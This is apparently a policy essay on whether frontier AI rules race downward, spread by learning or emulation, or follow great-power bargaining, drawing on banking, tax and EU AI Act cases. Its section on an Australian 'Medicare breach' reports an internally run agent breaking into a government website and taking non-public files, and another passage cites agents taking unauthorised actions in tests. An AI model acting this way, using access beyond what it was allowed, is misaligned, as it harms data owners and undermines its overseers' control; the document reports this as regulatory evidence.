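Oates and Schwab identify some cases in which their result can fail. If a town taxes capital at more than the cost of the services it provides, it loses revenue whenever a factory leaves. In the example above, the first step would cost the town €45 million in wages and perhaps €10 million in tax, so the town would no longer tighten the limit. But the country wouldn't lose the €10 million, because another town would collect it. A town that subsidises capital has the opposite incentive and sets its limit too strictly. The result can also fail when a town's residents have different interests,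 for instance because some live on wages and others don't.

The model assumes that no company or government is large enough to influence prices. Revesz accepts in his 1997 reply to critics, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, that a company with market power could extract rules that are too lax, and that a state with market power could impose rules that are too strict. Both kinds of power exist in frontier AI, which has a handful of leading developers and a few very large markets, so we can't tell from economic theory alone which way competition will push the rules.

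Swire disputes the assumption that officials know the consequences of their choices. They would have to predict how many factories a looser rule would attract, how much wages and pollution would rise, and how residents would weigh one against the other. The problem is harder for AI regulators. A developer can estimate what a testing duty costs, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Officials may then give too much weight to the cost because they have a figure for it.

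Even well-informed officials may not do what their citizens want. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of residents who each have little at stake, so Swire expects states to protect the environment too little. Revesz replies that companies can lobby a federal government too. Swire also describes the reverse problem, in which local opponents block a facility that would do more good than harm overall.

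The most serious failure occurs when harm crosses borders. A state that lets a power station send smoke over its border gains jobs and tax revenue, while people in the neighbouring state become ill. Revesz agrees that this can justify central rules where the states are unlikely to reach an agreement themselves. His example is tall chimneys, which carry smoke further away. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required each state to meet standards for its own air, which gave states an incentive to encourage tall chimneys. The United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

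The Oates and Schwab model fits frontier AI poorly for the same reason. A criminal in one country can use a model developed in another, and a thief who copies its weights can send them anywhere. When a government makes its developers work more slowly and carefully, its own economy bears much of the cost, but people in every country benefit from the added safety.

### A race in numbers

A race to the bottom is likely when four conditions hold. First, companies can move, or at least put their next investment elsewhere. Second, the rules cost enough, compared with things like skilled staff and electricity, to affect that decision. Third, governments notice when companies leave and respond by changing their rules. Fourth, some of the harm from weak rules falls on other countries. A race can happen without the fourth condition, but cross-border harm gives each government less reason to keep a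 strict rule.

Suppose two identical countries, A and B, are each considering a safety rule for AI developers. Each country's rule would prevent €3 billion of harm a year at home and €3 billion in the other country, and would cost the adopting country €2 billion in compliance. If only one country adopts the rule, business worth €3 billion moves to the other.

| Invented figures, € billion a year | Country A's result if business can move | Country A's result if business can't move |
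|---|---|---|
| Both countries regulate | +4 | +4 |
| Only A regulates | −2 | +1 |
| Only B regulates | +6 | +3 |
| Neither regulates | 0 | 0 |

When business can move, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better without the rule whatever the other does. If B regulates, A gets 4 by regulating too and 6 by not regulating. If B doesn't regulate, A loses 2 by regulating alone and gets 0 by not regulating. B faces the same choice, so neither regulates and each gets 0, although each would get 4 if both regulated.

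In the last column, no business moves, and the other assumptions stay the same. Each country then does better with the rule whatever the other does, so both regulate without needing an agreement.

The general condition is short. Let *H* be the harm that a country's rule prevents at home, *F* the harm it prevents in the other country, *C* the cost of compliance and *M* the business that moves if only one country regulates. A country gains by regulating if:

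H > C + M

But both countries gain from regulating together if:

H + F > C

The countries are stuck when the second condition holds and the first doesn't.

Setting *M* to zero does not always solve the problem. If the rule cost each country €2 billion and prevented €1 billion of harm at home and €5 billion abroad, neither country would adopt it, even if no company could move. Revesz insists on distinguishing a race from cross-border harm because they call for different remedies. A government can reduce *M* by regulating products where they are sold, as the EU does. But getting governments to take account of harm to foreigners requires an agreement, a payment or a threat.

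### Bank capital and taxes on interest

Governments have sometimes stopped competition from weakening rules by agreeing on common ones. *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) compares a successful attempt in banking with a failed one in taxation. In both cases, money could cross borders easily, so governments feared losing business to countries with weaker rules or lower taxes.

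The banking rules concerned capital, which lets a bank absorb losses. Banks with less capital could compete more aggressively, and by the early 1980s international competition had driven capital levels down. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not meet its interest payments, and governments feared that the crisis would bring down large banks elsewhere. Central bankers discussed a common minimum for capital at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. They disagreed widely because Swiss banks held capital worth about 7 per cent of their assets, while French banks held less than 2 per cent. By early 1986 participants admitted that agreement looked unlikely.

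After the bank Continental Illinois collapsed in 1984, Congress pressed the US Federal Reserve for rules that would make banks safer, but American bankers opposed any standard that applied only to them. In July 1986 the Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England, and six months later they announced a joint standard. Other central banks were furious. But the agreement carried an implicit threat that foreign banks might have to meet the standard to operate in New York and London, and no international bank could do without those markets.

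Japan, home to seven of the world's ten largest banks, then joined with some revisions. That left the remaining countries with little to gain by holding out, and they approved a common standard in July 1988. Credit rating agencies began to use the standard, so banks with too little capital had to pay more to borrow from other banks. Countries outside the original group also adopted it.

The tax case started in a similar way. In February 1989 the European Commission proposed that every member state withhold a 15 per cent tax from interest on savings and bonds. Several members already had such a tax, but Luxembourg did not. Germany had introduced one that January, and investors were already moving money abroad to avoid it. The German government decided in April to abolish its tax, and in May the finance ministers dropped the Commission's plan.

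Belgium cut its own rate from 25 to 10 per cent in 1990 to stop money from flowing to Luxembourg. The cut cost 0.9 per cent of national income in the first year. Germany tried again in 1993 with a 30 per cent tax. It collected 11 billion marks that year instead of the 24 billion it had expected. Germany and Belgium pressed for a common European tax, but Britain and Luxembourg opposed it and the plan failed again.

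The two cases differed in how each new member affected the countries outside. As more financial centres adopted the capital standard, a bank that ignored it had fewer places to do business, which made holding out more expensive. With taxes on interest, holding out became more profitable as more countries joined, because more money moved to places without the tax. Genschel and Plümper point out that the European Community had much stronger institutions than the club of central banks in Basel. Its effort to tax interest still failed, so they look to the countries' interests for the explanation.

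Rules on the sale of AI models look more like the banking case. Each large market that requires safety tests makes an untested model harder to sell, and insurers or business customers could add to the pressure, as the rating agencies did. Rules on research, training and internal use are closer to the tax case, because a developer might do that work in one country and sell the results in another. Still, a laboratory is much harder to move than a bank deposit. The banking agreement also depended on the United States and Britain being willing to threaten to restrict access to their markets.

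### Races between developers and between governments

AI researchers have modelled races between developers rather than countries. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins, and the risk of disaster depends on the winner's safety effort.

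For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 that puts 0.3 into safety scores 0.5 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 that ignores safety. Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. They also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

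*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and co-authors, models a race between developers over many rounds. Developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a disaster. When the race can be won quickly, these developers tend to win at society's expense, and regulation helps. But private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of speed and risk. For other combinations, developers either choose safety anyway or take risks that benefit society on balance, so regulation could do harm.

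These models are of little use for studying countries until we add a government that wants the developers on its territory to beat foreign ones. A national safety law can then stop domestic developers from cutting safety to get ahead of one another, but it may slow all of them relative to foreign rivals. How much that slowdown matters depends on whether finishing first brings a decisive and lasting advantage, which the models assume.

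*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) examines how governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote national interests, while companies try to shape those rules in their favour. If countries have different rules, companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business to fall under the most convenient ones. A developer might train a model where copyright law is permissive and sell it elsewhere. Governments can block this by insisting on their own rules, but then companies face a patchwork of requirements.

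Lancieri and his co-authors think this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. They also expect conflicting interests and high stakes to hinder wider harmonisation and push countries towards isolation. The Basel agreement began as a club of two, the United States and Britain, which already had similar banking systems. But the governments that matter most for frontier AI include the United States and China, which regard each other as their main competitor.

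### Does weaker regulation buy security?

Politicians often use competition with other countries as an argument for fewer rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In May the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

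Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should loosen AI rules to stay ahead of its rivals, and argues that this reasoning fails even for a government that cares only about national security. It assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty, and that weak safeguards make it easier for adversaries and criminals to obtain dangerous capabilities.

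In the race models, cutting safety is a sensible choice for each developer, and the bad outcome comes from everyone making it. Abiri thinks instead that governments gain nothing by cutting safety, even if their rivals do. In the example above, this means *M* is small and *H* is large, so a well-informed government would regulate alone. If he is right, governments have made a mistake that better evidence could correct. Under the race models, better evidence would not be enough without an agreement between governments.

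The shrinking gap supports Abiri less than it first appears, because a short lead could still be valuable if a country could use it to gain a military advantage, or to automate AI research and extend the lead. His claim that regulation does little to slow developers also relies heavily on research about environmental rules, which may not apply to a duty to delay a model's release. His argument about theft and misuse is stronger. A country that fails to protect its developers' model weights gives away its lead, so a security duty can help preserve the lead that people cite as a reason not to regulate.

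### The EU's delay as a test case

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act looks like the retreat that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. It became law on 27 July, six days before the main rules on high-risk uses were due to apply.

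| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

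The law firm Cobalt notes that other transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Some rules became stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to two practical problems, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A company that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard in October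 2026, when the others were still unfinished. Without the delay, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply before it had an agreed way to show that it did, regardless of what other countries were doing.

Yet the EU applied its duties for frontier models without standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead. A similar stopgap would have been harder to write for high-risk uses, which range from medical devices to credit scoring and involve far more companies. But the EU could have chosen to find a substitute for the standards rather than postpone the rules.

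Late standards also don't explain the parts of the amendment that permanently lighten the rules. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk group. It also extends relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones.

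Competitiveness is a better explanation for these changes. AKOS (2026), the Slovenian communications regulator, says the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens to make the EU more competitive in technology. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees the same aim in the language around the amendment, but calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only gained time.

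Foreign pressure may have contributed too. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules, and Vance gave his Paris speech nine months before the Commission's proposal. The timing fits this explanation better than the content does. A package designed to satisfy Washington would probably have done more for the few American companies that bear most of the duties for frontier models. The EU kept those duties, began enforcing them on schedule and gave the AI Office more power.

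The same evidence counts against a race to the bottom over frontier safety. If the EU had been competing for frontier developers, the obvious step would have been to relax the duties on them. Instead it mostly helped companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of which can't escape the rules by moving. Lower costs may well help these companies compete, but that is a weaker mechanism than the threat of relocation. Another possible explanation for why the frontier duties survived is that they had already applied for almost a year. Governments often find it easier to postpone a rule that has not taken effect than to repeal one that companies already follow.

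The new deadline of December 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the high-risk rules again, it will no longer have its main practical reason for delay, and competition will look like a much stronger explanation.

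## The view that governments learn from and imitate one another

A government may also copy a foreign law without any economic pressure to do so, either because the law has worked (learning) or because the government admires the country that passed it (emulation). The difference matters for safety because a government that emulates may adopt a rule that has already failed abroad, which a government that learns will avoid.

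### How to tell learning from emulation

If governments are learning, they adopt a law after it has produced results, and they pay more attention to how well it worked than to who passed it. Bad results slow the law's spread or reverse it. If governments are emulating, they adopt a law soon after a respected or similar country does, and bad results have little effect on its spread.

A government's reason for copying a law should also affect the copy's content and enforcement. A government that is learning from another has reason to keep the parts that worked and change the rest. One that copies a law for the standing it brings can get most of that standing on the day the law passes, so it has less reason to pay for inspectors afterwards.

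Suppose a country passes a law that makes AI developers report incidents, and two neighbours are watching. The first neighbour is sceptical and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such laws bring dangerous flaws to light. The second is more hopeful and puts the chance at 60 per cent. Each will have the law if its estimate is above 50 per cent. They update their estimates with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the law works ÷ chance of this result if it doesn't)

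| Result abroad (invented figures) | Chance if the law works | Chance if it doesn't | Sceptic's new estimate | Hopeful neighbour's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports lead regulators to a serious flaw | 40% | 5% | 67% | 92% |
| Developers file only a few reports | 50% | 40% | 24% | 65% |
| A developer hides a serious incident for a year | 5% | 40% | 3% | 16% |

The discovery of a flaw is eight times as likely if the law works as if it doesn't, so it persuades the sceptical neighbour. A small number of reports could mean that little went wrong or that developers kept quiet, so neither neighbour changes its decision. The hidden incident leads the hopeful neighbour to drop its bill. A neighbour that was emulating rather than learning would have passed the law at the start and kept it in all three cases.

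Real cases are harder to sort into learning and imitation, because admired countries often have competent regulators and therefore good results. To separate the two, researchers need cases where an obscure country succeeded or an admired one failed. Meseguer has looked for learning in market reforms such as privatisation, for which there are decades of data from many countries.

The dates of AI rules can help distinguish learning from imitation. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so any government that copied the EU's duties before then could not have known how they worked when backed by penalties.

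### Crum's case for experimentalism

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, expects the EU AI Act to influence other countries mainly as an example they can study, rather than through the size of the European market. Crum draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, which describes how governments act when they face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and none can set rules for the rest. Each tries its own approach, monitors the others, and copies what seems to work, allowing for differences in circumstances. Their rules may converge over time or stay different.

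Crum sees this theory and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum rather than opposites, and gives three main reasons for thinking experimentalism fits the Act better.

The first is uncertainty. European privacy law dealt with a fairly familiar problem, but nobody can reliably estimate many of the risks from AI. Crum adds that AI companies have some interest in being regulated because they need customers to trust their products.

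Crum's second reason is that he expects a fragmented AI market in which sellers can easily offer different versions in different countries. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, which helps a few companies dominate. He thinks AI applications work more like plug-ins, because a customer can replace one model with another.

Finally, Crum describes the Act as procedural. Apart from a few bans and disclosure duties, it mostly requires companies to assess risks, keep records and justify their choices. It leaves the details to standards bodies and codes of practice, and a company usually gets a chance to fix a problem before it faces a fine. The Act also combines two strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk uses and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. Crum thinks one strategy may eventually dominate. He also thinks other countries will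 struggle to copy such an open-ended law, and that the EU will probably revise it in light of experience elsewhere.

The argument about uncertainty applies more strongly to frontier models than to AI in general. Uncertainty gives governments a reason to learn from one another, but they also need results to learn from.

The argument about the market resembles Engler's and has the same weakness when applied to frontier models, which a few companies make and provide to customers in many countries.

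Crum is right that the frontier duties are procedural, since Article 55 does not define how much risk is acceptable. He also says the Act does not address existential threats, but the Code of Practice partly fills that gap by requiring its signatories to consider loss of control.

Governments can copy procedural rules. California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, and New York copied much of the law almost word for word. A legislature may even find a procedural rule easier to copy, because it doesn't have to decide which tests a model must pass.

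There is also little sign yet that the EU is learning from abroad. It revised the Act in 2026, as Crum would expect, but the official reasons were late standards and slow national authorities in Europe. Crum makes a good case that no single government will set the world's AI rules. His evidence that governments will choose among rules by their results is weaker, because governments would also copy selectively if they were choosing whom to imitate.

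### Where officials and experts meet

Contact between experts seems to have helped pollution rules spread. AI officials also have many forums where they can meet, though few of these create legal duties.

| Channel | What it produces | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Shared testing methods and joint tests | Nothing |
| AI summits | Declarations by governments, promises by companies | Nothing in law |
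| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Public reports by developers on how they manage risk | Nothing, since reporting is voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries that ratify must assess and reduce risks to these, but need not adopt specific duties for frontier developers |
| Technical standards | Agreed methods for testing and managing AI | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires them |

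AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain set one up in 2023, and other countries followed. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 to evaluate new AI capabilities and share information, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institutes formed an international network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare ways of testing models and run some tests together, which could eventually give regulators results they all trust. However, Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings.

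Britain's experience suggests that a country can spread expertise in AI safety without having binding rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a leader in coordinating safety work, although it lacks the EU's market power and America's direct influence over AI companies. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration. Other governments could copy its AI safety institute, but Britain had no law on the development of frontier models for them to copy. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate that development. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a legal power to get access to models.

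The summits may have had more effect through companies than through governments. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California and New York now require such frameworks by law, and the EU's Code contains a similar provision. Another country that requires them may therefore have copied one of these laws or started from the companies' promise. Agreement between governments was harder to maintain. Crum notes that at the Paris summit in 2025, China and every EU member supported the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

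The Hiroshima framework lets officials compare what developers say about their own safety practices. This could help a government draft a rule, but a company's account of its testing is weak evidence that the testing works.

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these channels that can bind governments directly, though ratifying countries have some choice over how they apply it to private companies. Its reach is uneven. Schwab and colleagues count eleven countries from outside the Council that helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and the rest were rich. None were in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

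Technical standards can bring foreign ideas into a law before it spreads to other countries, as Engler noted of the AI Act. Crum expects codes of practice for general-purpose models to do the same, because the developers and experts who contribute to them bring experience from other markets.

These channels help officials learn how to regulate but give governments little reason to start. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, who expect meaningful coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Australia had a small incident of that kind in 2026.

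### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

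The delay caused at least as much anger as the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff took about 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

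The breach did not persuade Australia to regulate AI, because the government changed course before anyone in it knew about the breach. In April, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI to draft them, with legislation expected in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

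The plans grew in scope. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes a September consultation paper that proposed safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models in Australia. These conditions would probably not have covered an American company's agent that reached an Australian website from abroad. In October a parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the same committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

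On 10 November, the government proposed duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
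- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose large penalties, though the government has not said how large. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one recommendation is that officials consider changing criminal law, possibly by making it an offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Accepting that recommendation does not commit the government to creating the offence. By the start of December, Australia had enacted none of the six duties, and the legislation was still due in 2027.

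The list resembles the European and Californian rules, which already include incident reports and safety frameworks. However, there is no bill to compare with them, and Australian politicians present the plan as home-grown, though they would have an obvious reason to do so even if they had borrowed it. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, the July announcement, makes Australian values the benchmark. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes the committee's final report in similar terms. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that Albanese also hopes to "influence how the world tackles this challenge".

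The breach can explain only some of the proposals. A government that waited almost three months to hear about an intrusion doesn't need a foreign example to want faster reports. The duty to publish a safety framework is the most likely to have come from abroad, because the lack of a framework had nothing to do with the breach or the delay.

The definition of an incident in Australia's eventual bill could provide more evidence of how California's law influenced it. SB 53 had been in force for almost six months when the breach happened, but it generally counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It would probably not have required OpenAI to report this breach to anyone, and the reports it does require go to a Californian office, not to Canberra. If Australia writes a broader definition, it may have learned from the narrowness of California's. If it copies California's wording,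 emulation or a wish to spare companies extra work is more likely.

The breach may affect other countries too. The British committee's report lists AI agents' access to government systems among several incidents that have damaged public trust. If Britain and Australia both require incident reports in 2027, they may have reacted to the same events rather than to each other, like the two countries in the blackout example.

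### Why a quiet year proves little

Governments can learn from an incident that a problem is serious without learning which law would solve it. Australian officials learned from the breach that AI agents can get into government systems and that developers may be slow to report it, but not whether independent evaluations or safety frameworks would have prevented the breach.

To find that out, a government would want to compare countries with and without the law, but for catastrophes this takes far too long. Suppose an unregulated country has a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a law that works would halve it to 5 per cent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 95 per cent if the law works and 90 per cent if it doesn't. The sceptical neighbour, who began with a 20 per cent estimate that the law works, would raise it to only 21 per cent after one such year.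 It would take 26 consecutive years without a catastrophe to bring the estimate above 50 per cent. If the annual risk without a working law were 1 per cent, it would take about 275 years.

More countries provide less additional evidence if they all use the same few models, because they share much of the same risk. Ten countries with the law would provide ten years without an incident for every calendar year, but their records would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, which is a version of Galton's problem.

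In this example, a catastrophe in a country with the law should lower the sceptic's estimate of the probability that the law works from 20 to 11 per cent. But the catastrophe would probably also make voters everywhere demand more regulation, and their governments might well adopt the same law even though it had failed to prevent the catastrophe.

Governments can learn more from events that are common and less serious. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs. When incidents are this frequent, a regulator could see within months whether a new safeguard made them rarer. That wouldn't prove that the safeguard prevents catastrophes, but it would give other governments better grounds than prestige for adopting it. Schwab and colleagues also cite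 a comparison of incident rules in California and the EU, which found no duty to report near misses. Regulators in both places may therefore never receive much of the evidence most useful to other countries.

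## The view that the most powerful governments decide

A much larger economy can reward a government for choosing one rule or punish it for choosing another, so even a government that studies foreign laws carefully may have little say in its own rules. Some political scientists think this kind of power usually determines which rules countries adopt. If they are right, common rules for frontier AI depend mainly on whether the United States, the European Union and China want the same rules.

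### Drezner's agreement between great powers

Daniel Drezner claims in *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), that agreement between the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He expects disputes between them to produce rival standards. He measures power by the size of a country's market, and at the time he counted two great powers, the United States and the EU.

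Whether the most powerful governments agree on common rules depends on what each would gain from them and on its adjustment costs, the costs of changing its existing rules. Suppose that common safety tests would be worth €5 billion to the United States and the same to the EU, and that switching to the other side's tests would cost either of them €3 billion. Each would rather the other switched, but both would gain from a deal on either set of tests. If switching cost €12 billion, the side that switched would lose €7 billion overall. The other side would gain only €5 billion, so it couldn't cover that loss and still benefit from the deal.

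Drezner expects adjustment costs to be highest in mature industries whose workers and owners can't easily move into another business, because those people have the most reason to lobby against change. The least globalised parts of an economy may therefore do the most to block global rules.

His theory allows for four outcomes, depending on whether the great powers agree and whether smaller countries go along with them.

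| | Smaller countries side with at least one great power | Smaller countries object |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Common rules, as for the technical running of the internet | Rules set by a small club, as for finance after the crises of the 1990s |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards, as for genetically modified crops | Sham standards, as for internet content |

In finance, the United States and the EU wanted stricter rules that would be costly for banks in developing countries. They worked through small groups such as the Financial Stability Forum because larger institutions gave the objectors more say. On genetically modified crops, neither power persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them. Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) explains that sham standards look like rules but are too loose to have any effect.

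Drezner admits that one case might not fit his view. In 2001 campaigners won the Doha Declaration, which gave countries more freedom to set aside drug patents to protect public health. But he argues that the victory didn't last, because the United States then signed trade deals with individual countries, and these deals contained stricter patent rules. Ann Florini, answering him in Cato Unbound (2007), thinks he has a useful point about governments but "badly overstates his case" by dismissing companies, campaigners and smaller states.

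Drezner has since added China to his list of great powers, so an effective agreement now needs three governments with very different political systems. But frontier AI is a young industry, and few companies have organised their work around one country's safety rules, so adjustment costs should be lower now than in ten years. However, the United States and China also care about which of them leads, so either might reject a rule that slowed both equally if it thought it was ahead.

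### Simmons's four combinations

Drezner's theory covers bargaining between great powers. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, examines how other countries respond after one dominant centre changes its rules unilaterally. In finance, that centre was the United States, often together with Britain. She asks whether other countries gain by copying the new rule, and whether their refusal would harm the centre.

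| | Refusal harms the centre | Refusal does the centre little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Spontaneous convergence, with technical help (bank capital) | Spontaneous convergence, with little help (accounting) |
| **Others gain by refusing** | Pressure (money laundering) | Neglect (information sharing between securities regulators) |

The Basel standard, discussed earlier, covers bank capital. A badly run foreign bank could bring down American banks that had lent to it, so the American government cared how other countries regulated their banks. But those countries had their own reason to copy the standard, because a bank with less capital looked unsafe to the banks it dealt with. In a survey of 129 countries in the 1990s, 92 per cent said they followed a method like Basel's. The International Monetary Fund pressed some borrowers to adopt the standard, but Simmons thinks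 market pressure mattered far more. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds a similar motive in poorer countries, where banks and regulators adopt international standards to improve their reputation with foreign investors.

American accounting rules also spread through the market. American regulators required any company listed on a US stock exchange to use them. For 1993, Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules but a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones. Companies adopted the American rules anyway to reach American investors. The US government had little reason to press other governments to adopt them, since poor accounting abroad did the United States little harm.

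With money laundering, unlike bank capital, a country that kept banking secrecy could attract more money as others gave it up, while the United States suffered from the crimes that the money supported. In 1986 the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime. Congress first threatened to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payments system, but this achieved little. In 1989 the rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and publicly criticises governments that fall short. Turkey changed its law after the task force imposed sanctions on it. The task force also attacked a Seychelles law that offered immunity from prosecution to people who invested more than $10 million. By 2001 most industrialised countries had made money laundering a crime, but much of Asia had not.

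In the last combination, other countries don't want the rule and the centre doesn't mind if they don't adopt it. Simmons expects no convergence in this case unless someone has a political reason to push for it.

### Where frontier AI fits

The scheme starts from a new rule at the centre, but the United States has no federal frontier safety law. If Congress passed one that required independent tests and strong protection of model weights, different countries, and different parts of the law, would fall into different categories.

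The law would spread as the bank capital standard did only if customers avoided models from countries without it. Some businesses and insurers might do so. But a bank that lends to a weak bank can lose its own money, while a company that buys a badly tested model would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Most customers would probably care more about price and ability. The format of safety reports is more like an accounting standard, since developers would save work by using one format everywhere and the US government would lose little if France wanted a different one.

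Most countries have no frontier developer and would gain little by copying the tests. Their refusal would do the United States little harm, so Simmons's scheme predicts that the United States would ignore them. The prediction would change if one of them began to host large training runs.

For countries that do have frontier developers, the rule belongs in the same category as rules against money laundering. These countries could attract business by refusing it, and a dangerous or stolen model from one of them could harm Americans. The scheme therefore predicts pressure on the few countries where the rule would matter most. Simmons expects a dominant centre to target particular countries when the source of harm stays in one place, and to build an international institution when it can move. Training needs enormous data centres, which governments can find and bargain over, but model weights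 can move anywhere once they are public.

This prediction fits China poorly, because China is too large for a task force to embarrass the way it can embarrass Turkey or the Seychelles. Simmons also thought the United States was so dominant in finance that it could keep its own rules whatever other countries did. American politicians who argue that safety rules would give China the lead in AI clearly don't think the United States is that dominant there.

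Simmons's scheme also allows for a dominant centre that loosens its rules. If Washington prefers light regulation, it may see strict European rules as harmful, since American companies have to pay to comply with them. The scheme then predicts that Washington will press the EU to deregulate.

### Washington prefers promises to laws

The US government has tried to prevent binding AI rules at home as well as abroad. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposed ban on state AI regulation, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the order as a "stick" because states could lose federal funding if their AI laws conflict with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed some of their rules. California and New York kept their frontier AI laws, and Illinois added one in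 July 2026 that requires independent audits.

A White House proposal would go further by overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican in the House have drafted a rival bill that would turn the states' duties for frontier AI into federal law, require outside assessments and override other state laws. Neither proposal had become law by the start of December.

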